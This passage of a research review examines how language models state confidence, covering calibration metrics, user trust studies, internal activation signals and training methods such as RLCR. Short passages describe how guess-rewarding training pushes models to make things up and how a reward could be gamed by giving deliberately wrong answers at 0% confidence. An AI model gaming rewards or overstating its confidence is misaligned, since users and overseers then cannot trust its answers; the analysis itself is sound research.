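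This effect can be large. The ideal subject in the example has a d′ and a true meta-d′ of 2, but the formula gives 1.12 if the subject reports high confidence beyond half a standard deviation, 1.30 beyond one, and 1.50 beyond two.

Another problem is that the ratio can equal 1 however good or bad the confidence ratings are. The standard method calculates d′ from the subject's answers and meta-d′ from its confidence ratings. Dai and Wang's formula for d′ also uses the shares of right and wrong answers above a confidence cut, so the ratio compares two cuts through the same set of ratings. If the cuts are in the same place, the ratio is exactly 1.

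The standard method requires a two-way choice between fixed categories, and none of their three question sets offers one. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, abandoned meta-d′ for this reason after using it on open-ended questions in an earlier version of the paper. Servajean and Servajean are less strict, noting that researchers can relabel the answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and run the fit, but that the method's assumptions may then fail.

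This table gives Dai and Wang's averages for all seven models. The last column uses one of the two cutoffs they name, which counts a report as high if it is more than 90% of the way up the scale.

| Scale | "Meta-d′" | Ratio | Reports that count as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 5 only |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 10 only |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 19 and 20 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 46 to 50 |
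| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 91 to 100 |

The same cut therefore requires different levels of stated confidence on different scales. On a 0–10 scale, only a claim of absolute certainty counts as high. On a 60–100 scale, the cut falls at 96, so a report of 95 counts as high on the ordinary scale but low on this one. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the average meta-d′ by about 5%, and changing only the ideal subject's willingness to report high confidence shifted its score by more than that.

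Dai and Wang also describe setting the confidence cuts as the standard method does, so their program may have come closer to a proper fit than their formulas suggest. The 0–20 scale kept its advantage when the prompt and the randomness of the models' replies were changed, but repeating the comparison doesn't correct a fault in the measure. Comparing the AUROC for each scale would have been a simpler test, but their tables give it only for 0–100.

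Even the AUROC of 0.79 reported for Gemini, averaged over the three question sets, is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on about two thirds of the questions in each set, including many that it got wrong. Because those answers are tied, its AUROC couldn't exceed about 0.64 on any of the sets, even if it had ordered the rest perfectly. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, so the case for a 0–20 scale needs an independent replication.

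### What crowded reports do to ECE and relabelling

The 0–20 scale also had a lower ECE for every model, but Dai and Wang's checks show that this result depends heavily on how they grouped the answers. The next table gives the ECE on the exam questions, first with groups that cover equal stretches of the scale and then with groups that contain equal numbers of answers.

| Model and scale | Equal stretches | Equal numbers |
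|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

With equal stretches, the shorter scale appears to remove about a third of each model's calibration error. With equal numbers, it removes only 0.003.

The choice of groups matters this much because GPT-5.2 wrote 95 on 41% of the exam questions, so changing one boundary can move all those answers to another group. If the scorer used ten groups of equal size instead, the answers marked 95 would fill about four of them, and the scorer would have to split identical reports between those groups by some arbitrary rule.

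Crowding also limits recalibration, because answers that share an old label also share the new one. Gemini gave two thirds of its answers a confidence of 100. Relabelling these as 79% would correct the overconfidence, but the model was right on 78% of all questions, so a user would learn almost nothing from the new label beyond the model's overall accuracy.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a more extreme case in a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. On trivia questions, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers and got 57% right. The AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance, and relabelling those near-maximum reports as 57% would not change it. Signals inside the model separated right from wrong answers much better, so the model had information that its stated confidence did not reflect. Crowding can also spoil training,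 because a model trained mostly on examples marked 95% may learn to write 95% every time.

### How users read a model's confidence

Users may interpret a confidence number differently from how the prompt intended, even when the number is well calibrated. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of confidence indicators. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

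The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

In the final experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions also showed high or low confidence with a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

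On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. They therefore tended to judge even low-confidence answers as more accurate than not, which is hard to reconcile with reading "30%" as a 30% chance of being right. These averages combine all the indicators, but Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of high or low confidence depended on which indicator people saw.

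Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. In the experiment, percentages led to slightly less initial trust than labels. Lower trust isn't necessarily worse, since many of the answers were wrong. But the researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows how much an indicator influences people but not whether a well-calibrated one would help them.

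People's trust rose by about half a point on a five-point scale when they learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.4 points when they learned it was wrong. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell further when the chatbot had been confident about a wrong answer. They suggest that a confident error breaks an expectation that the indicator created. Part of the larger fall may simply be because high confidence had already raised people's trust, so it had further to fall.

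A model's confidence can also affect how sure users are of their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their average rating was about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Ratings differed less between correct and incorrect advice, by about 0.1 points.

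## Comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal signals

When a person reports 90% confidence, a psychologist has to infer what produced that number from bets, response times and the effects of changing the response scale. If a language model's weights are public, a researcher can record every number the model computes in producing its stated confidence, and can also change some of those numbers and run the model again.

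### Token probabilities before and after later training

Token probability was the first internal signal that researchers compared with accuracy. One reason to expect it to be well calibrated after a model's initial training is that this training uses the logarithmic score to grade the model's prediction of each token. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the model does best on average by giving each possible next token the probability that it comes next. If a text contains a multiple-choice question and then "Answer:", the next token is a letter, and usually the right one. A model that predicts such texts well should therefore put about 70% on "B" in cases where B is right about 70% of the time.

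*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists several other works that found the same. In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested models after this later training and found that the probabilities the models wrote down were better calibrated than the token probabilities of their answers.

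*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports the early finding about base models, which have had only the initial training. It found that they are well calibrated over meanings as well as over single tokens. If 60 of a base model's 100 answers to an open question mean the same thing in different words, that meaning is right about 60% of the time across many such questions.

The advantage of written confidence over token probability has been less consistent. In Kim and Kang's experiments, written confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was better than token probability measured after a bare question but worse than token probability measured after the original prompt, which had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the preceding text determined which of the two signals did better. Token probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations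 after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

Written reasoning also makes token probability harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues found that in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability, and often slightly better. But these models had reasoned in writing before answering. If the reasoning ends with "the answer is", followed by C, the model is almost certain to give C as its final answer, however weak the reasoning was. The token probability then mostly measures whether the model will repeat its own conclusion.

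### A signal on the line after the answer

To find out where a model's stated confidence comes from, researchers have to look at earlier stages of the computation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where they all work. The model first answered trivia questions, getting 77% right. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

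For each token of text, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers, 62 in this case. The activations at one token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. In the prompt, a line break followed the answer, and the request for a rating came after the line break. Anything in the activations at the line break must therefore have formed without the request. (The prompt did begin by mentioning an answer that the model had "previously provided", which might hint that some judgement was coming.)

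The first experiment used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations as it runs. The researchers took 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference couldn't come from whether the answers were correct. On other questions, adding this difference at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. This worked best in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon just before the rating, but in later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

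Patching tests whether the activations at a single token in a single layer hold enough information to restore a result. The researchers overwrote the activations at the answer with an average from other answers, and the confidence rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none.

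These results might only mean that the line break stores the answer itself, so the researchers also swapped line-break activations between questions. A high rating fell when the question received activations from one with a low rating, and a low rating rose after the opposite swap. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for the general disruption. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, so the swap must have transferred something about confidence.

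Finally, they blocked information from flowing between particular tokens. With a short prompt, cutting the link from the line break to the final colon changed about 21% of the ratings. Cutting the colon's direct links to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model apparently forms a confidence signal as it finishes the answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating. But the effects are partial, so this is probably not the only route.

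The signal also reflects more than token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. That is a large share, given that the model's ratings from an earlier run explained only 40% of the variation in its later ratings.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but a richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. Much of the extra variation could be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

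The main results also held for a numerical scale and for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers, overwriting the line break had no effect, apparently because its written reasoning contained the same information.

### Two directions in smaller models

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for internal signals of both accuracy and stated confidence. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. In separate prompts, they asked the model only to solve a problem, only to rate its chance of solving the problem, and to do both in one reply, with the rating first.

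The main tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers fit the weights on one set of questions so that the sum predicts some quantity, then test the predictions on other questions. The first probe predicted how often the model would solve a problem in fifty attempts, using activations from before it started writing. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the observed success rate. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

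The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. To compare two sets of weights, u and v, Miao and Ungar used the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

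This is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, and one probe puts all its weight on the first while another puts all its weight on the second. The cosine between the probes would be 0, yet they would always give the same reading. Also, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Miao and Ungar recognised that the cosine wasn't enough and found ten directions for each quantity instead of one. In their most useful further test, they predicted stated confidence from the accuracy directions alone. This explained at most 5.6% of the variation, compared with all of it in the example of the paired activations, so the two signals seem to have been nearly unrelated in this model. They also removed the accuracy directions and found that stated confidence was still 96% to 99% as predictable as before,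 but the paired activations would give a similar result, since removing one leaves the other.

When the model only rated its chances of solving a problem, the average shift in activations from low to high confidence pointed slightly the same way as the shift from low to high accuracy, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its chances and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats effort on a hard problem as a sign that things are going well. But they say they always took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so being asked to solve the problem may have been enough to change the signal.

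They then tried to bring the stated numbers into line with the accuracy probe. For each problem, the probe estimated the success rate. The researchers had already worked out on other problems how much steering produced a given average rating, so they steered by that amount and averaged fifty ratings. This table gives the results on mathematics problems, in percentage points:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Average error per problem before | Average error per problem after |
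|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

The improvement is large, but the procedure steers the model to write roughly what the probe has estimated. The result shows that the probe's estimates were good and that steering can control the written number, but not that the model was close to reporting those estimates by itself. Printing the probe's estimate directly would be simpler, but the published comparison doesn't include that option.

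In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raised stated confidence in wrong answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the output of ten components with fixed averages cut the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. Steering the same components at moderate strength gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The answers were the same in both cases, so the fixed averages must have reduced resolution, improving calibration partly by making the stated confidence levels more alike.

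### Whether the two papers conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as the product of sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely detached from accuracy. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the main result | Gemma 3 27B, with later training | Qwen 2.5 7B, base version |
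| When the model gives its rating | After it has answered | Before it answers, or without answering |
| Question asked of the data | What produces the stated number? | Does the stated number share a direction with accuracy? |

The measurements are compatible because a signal can control the stated confidence while being only loosely related to whether the answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues found their signal at the line break after the answer, which doesn't exist in a prompt that asks for a rating first. A model that rates its chances in advance has to judge the problem rather than an answer it has already given.

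Still, the near-total separation in the smaller model can't hold everywhere, because Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and so must carry some information about accuracy. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with later training, and its ratings of its trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of only 0.06. The prompt, the subject matter or the later training must explain some of the difference, but neither paper varies them one at a time.

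### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a quantity, but not that the model uses that information. Kumaran and colleagues could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the activations at the token after the line break, but steering and patching there didn't change the confidence ratings. Just before the answer, a probe explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, yet changing those activations had no effect either.

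A probe for accuracy also uses information that the model lacks, because the researcher trains the probe on the answer key. Suppose a model is good at algebra and bad at geometry. Its activations will differ between the two subjects, since the model has to distinguish them to solve the problems. The probe could then learn from the key that geometry answers are usually wrong, even if nothing in the model represents that fact.

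One can test whether a probe relies on simple features of the text by trying to predict accuracy from those features alone. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used only the words and lengths of the question and first answer to predict whether a model's second answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.585, not far above the chance level of 0.5, so the probes in that experiment were probably not relying on such features. This test can't rule out that they used subtler cues about the type of question.

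Fitting a probe to outcomes also calibrates its output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes on a forecasting model gave a better-calibrated signal than its stated probabilities, and concluded that overconfidence is more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge. But relabelling the stated probabilities using past outcomes would also improve their calibration, without looking inside the model. Better resolution is stronger evidence, because relabelling can't create it. Cacioli reports AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on questions where the models' stated confidence performed close to chance.

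### Whether the accuracy signal is a private scale

To count as a private scale, a signal inside a model should rank answers well and also affect what the model reports, or what it does when being sure matters. The accuracy signal that Miao and Ungar found ranks problems well, but the model's stated confidence hardly reflects it. The signal at the line break is a better candidate, since changing it changes the stated confidence.

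The accuracy signal might still guide other behaviour, such as deciding whether to give an answer. Kumaran (2026) tested something close to this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, in a separate prompt, they chose between showing the answer to an imaginary user and saying "I don't know". This choice resembles a bet, although nothing was at stake.

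Stated confidence predicted whether the model would give or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. This gap could occur even if the model judged its reliability perfectly. Suppose a calibrated subject states 90% confidence for fifty answers and 60% for fifty others, then gives the first fifty and withholds the rest. Its confidence predicts its choices with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.70.

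Kumaran used token probability, recalibrated on separate questions, to measure the evidence for each answer. In the models that didn't reason in writing, token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and predicted the later choice about equally well. Kumaran then subtracted from stated confidence whatever token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). Stated confidence in these models seems to combine some evidence about the answer with a readiness to stand by it that has little to do with whether it is correct.

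The method assumes that token probability captures nearly all the relevant evidence. This assumption is doubtful for models that reason in writing, because their stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

The activations show a similar pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token right after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model received the prompt offering that choice. A probe for correctness at the same token reached only about 0.66, and the cosine between the two probes was −0.01. Results for Gemma 3 27B were similar. These results bring the larger models closer to Miao and Ungar's account, although the usual caution about cosines applies. The first probe also predicted the model's choice, not its stated confidence.

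This readiness may come partly from the model having given the answer itself. Kim and Kang cite a 2026 experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which chat models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was attributed to the user. When Zhao and colleagues replaced wrong answers with the correct ones, the model's stated confidence sometimes fell sharply.

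These findings help show whether an overconfident model misjudges its accuracy or just uses percentages in an unusual way. If only its use of percentages were unusual, its choices should track accuracy more closely than its percentages do. Instead, its choices tend to reflect the same errors as its percentages, as they did for the people who accepted bets on their 50-to-1 answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also looked for hidden knowledge of correctness that might guide such choices, and found none after accounting for stated confidence and token probability.

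This is limited evidence that the models were mistaken. The standard prompt in Kumaran's experiment told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry, and the models without written reasoning withheld from 6% to 83% of their answers. The main result held under a more neutral prompt. Even so, a model that generally sounds cautious about certain questions could give lower ratings and withhold more answers without estimating how reliable its answers are.

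For now, the accuracy signal looks more like the response times in Henmon's experiment with lines than like a private scale. Henmon could have used those times to guess which judgements were wrong, but that wouldn't make them the subject's own sense of being sure. The case for calling the signal a private scale would be stronger if changing it directly changed which answers the model withheld.

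## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Steering can bring a model's written percentages closer to its accuracy, but someone has to adjust the activations each time the model runs. Training changes the model itself, so that it writes better-calibrated percentages without that adjustment. As with people who received feedback on their calibration, it is harder to tell whether the improvement carries over to new tasks.

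### GPT-3 and arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) reported an early success in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, training it further on about 10,000 examples of what it should write. Each example contained an addition or subtraction problem, GPT-3's own answer (right or wrong) and a confidence level as a percentage.

The researchers chose the percentages by dividing the sums into narrow types, for instance by number of digits, and measuring how often GPT-3 got each type right. If it got 30% of one type right, they labelled every answer of that type 30%. This method can give easy sums low percentages. GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplication, so even "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label.

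The researchers then tested the model on two other kinds of question, keeping its original answers so that only the confidence could improve. One set had several right answers per question, such as "Name any prime number below 208". The other used multiplication and division. The table gives Brier scores:

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
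| Percentages written after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability without fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The best constant report for the training sums | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The constant report did badly on the first set because GPT-3 was right much more often there than on the training sums. The 31-point difference in accuracy added 0.311², or 0.097, to the constant's score. A constant equal to GPT-3's accuracy on the first set would have scored about 0.244. The fine-tuned model also beat that score, although it was underconfident, so its percentages helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

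On multiplication and division, the written percentages did no better than the constant, while token probability did much better. GPT-3's output layer therefore held useful information about those answers that the written percentages lacked.

In another version, the model wrote one of five words instead of a percentage. Meaningless names worked slightly better than words such as "lowest" and "highest". Fine-tuning lets researchers give a label its meaning through examples, whereas Cattell and Fullerton had to guess what "quite confident" meant to each observer.

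### Why ordinary training can favour high numbers

Developers usually train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. When training relies on human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, a second program trained on pairs of replies to predict which one people prefer.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same reply, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even for replies that people had rejected. The usual training pairs seldom include confidence scores, so a reward model can't learn from them that a bad answer should come with a low one.

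This bias can affect the language model. When the researchers asked for confidence scores in some of the training prompts and kept the ordinary reward model, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77% of a set of common-sense questions after reinforcement learning, with an ECE of 0.22, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% on almost every question. Its AUROC fell from 0.59 before reinforcement learning to 0.51 afterward.

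The evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning, without those prompts, is more mixed. Leng and colleagues say it harms calibration, but Llama's ECE fell in nine of their twelve comparisons. In several of those nine, the model's confidence barely changed while its accuracy rose closer to it.

They tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other adjusts the reward:

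reward = s + 2(s − s̄)(c − 0.5)

Here s is the reward model's score for the reply without its confidence statement, s̄ is a running average of such scores, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for a better-than-average reply and lowers it for a worse one. On the common-sense questions, ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.173, the first remedy 0.121 and the second 0.046. But AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, so the improvement came from stating confidence levels closer to actual accuracy, not from better separating right answers from wrong ones. Oskamp's students improved in the same way after they saw their calibration curves.

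The second remedy also has a theoretical flaw. The reward is linear in the stated confidence, c, so a model that maximised it perfectly would always report 0% or 100%, depending on whether the reply was likely to score above average.

Scoring that rewards guesses is another possible cause of overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues (2025), as cited in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), argue that rewarding a model for always answering encourages it to make things up. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

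This explains guessing better than overconfidence, since a model could guess and write "5%" beside the guess. But a reward that ignores the percentage gives the model no reason to do so.

### A reward that includes the percentage

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for right answers:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer stated with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. The method is called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards".

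Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(−c²) = p² − (c − p)²

As with the ordinary Brier score, the best report is c = p. The expected reward is then p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always scores higher on average. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.64, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.25.

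RLCR's reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that response earns 0, the least that an answer with honestly stated confidence can earn on average.

Some strictly proper scores don't work in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score (using natural logarithms), an honest report on an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, so it is the better choice for the model whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

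Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would meet questions it couldn't properly answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA: share right | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: share right | ECE | AUROC |
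|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row shows the score a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. It also raised AUROC, which it could not have done by only relabelling the old reports.

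RLCR's reward seems to matter more than its prompt, which asks the model to write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. When the researchers dropped the analysis at test time, ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. The model rewarded only for right answers still had an ECE of 0.34 when they added the analysis.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The researchers found the same weakness with a test that needs no answer key. They collected several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The total was usually close to 100% on HotpotQA but tended to be higher on unfamiliar questions.

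### Low numbers that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence reports that the model writes during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined the confidence that three models stated on mathematics problems before such training. Fewer than 5% of the reports were below 50%, and even the reports on wrong answers clustered at a few high numbers. Rounding alone doesn't explain why the numbers were high, because a model could round to 20% as easily as to 90%.

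The researchers trained one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR and compared its results on two mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on the harder benchmark, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Their explanation concerns how strongly each update changes the model. For a given answer, the model has some probability πᵢ of writing each possible confidence value. If uᵢ is the expected reward for that value and ū is the average over all the values the model might write, the update pushes the value up or down in proportion to

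πᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" on 98% of its attempts and "30%" on the other 2%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.63 for the first report and 0.21 for the second. Although "30%" is much better, the push towards it is only about 0.008, which is its frequency (0.02) times the amount by which its penalty falls below the model's average (0.41). If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or thirteen times as strong.

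This predicts slow learning rather than none, because the push toward the better number grows as the model states it more often. The evidence that the model fails to learn is also mixed. AUROC fell during RLCR training, but on eight mathematics test sets, average AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after it. The training curves may have looked worse because the researchers discarded questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, which are probably the easiest to tell apart.

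To address this, they fine-tuned the model before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 attempts at each question and gave each attempt a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that attempt (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the model solved a problem 40% of the time, its right answers got a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%, which average 40% over the attempts. They then selected equal numbers of examples at each target value. The model learned confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the right answers, so that it wouldn't imitate its own mistakes.

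| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning works best, and average accuracy rose slightly too. Four other reinforcement-learning methods also improved on average when they started from the fine-tuned model.

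Fine-tuning alone can worsen calibration, however. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model got about 95% right before and after fine-tuning, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Because accuracy was so high, nearly all of the error must be underconfidence. The balanced examples had taught the model to state low confidence on problems it usually got right. Adding RLCR brought the ECE back to 0.03.

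### A training set without doubt

A smaller experiment failed for a similar reason. Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in almost every trivia answer, and Cacioli wanted to improve this. The model answered 2,000 questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

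That left 1,107 questions, and 87% of them had a target confidence of 95%. The model could therefore do well in training by writing 95% every time. On fresh questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The rules Cacioli had set in advance required stopping the project after this result.

In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli trained a model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on pairing each answer with its correct target. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points.

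The follow-up taught the model to separate its more accurate answers from its less accurate ones, but not to state calibrated percentages. The model wrote 5% or 95% on more than 99% of the test questions. Answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time, and those marked 95% were right 77% of the time. The training data had few examples with confidence levels in between, because the model had got either all ten attempts right or all ten wrong on 85% of the training questions.

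The targets are based on the number of right answers, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli calls them a measure of self-consistency. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent but receive a target of 5%.

### Tracking accuracy or tracking consistency

Yax and colleagues studied the difference between these two signals directly. They trained ten fairly small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The confidence came from a probe trained together with each model, so the models didn't state it in words.

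For each question, accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how far the model concentrated its probability on any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right. Accuracy is 0.97 if the 97% option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

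After training, predicted accuracy had an average correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy on the test questions. The models' written confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the predictions after training came from a probe rather than from written numbers.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with its actual accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical questions from specialties left out of the training, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions that it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level, although its true accuracy was often lower.

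Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when the researchers tested them on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely predictions tended to follow consistency, although there was plenty of scatter.

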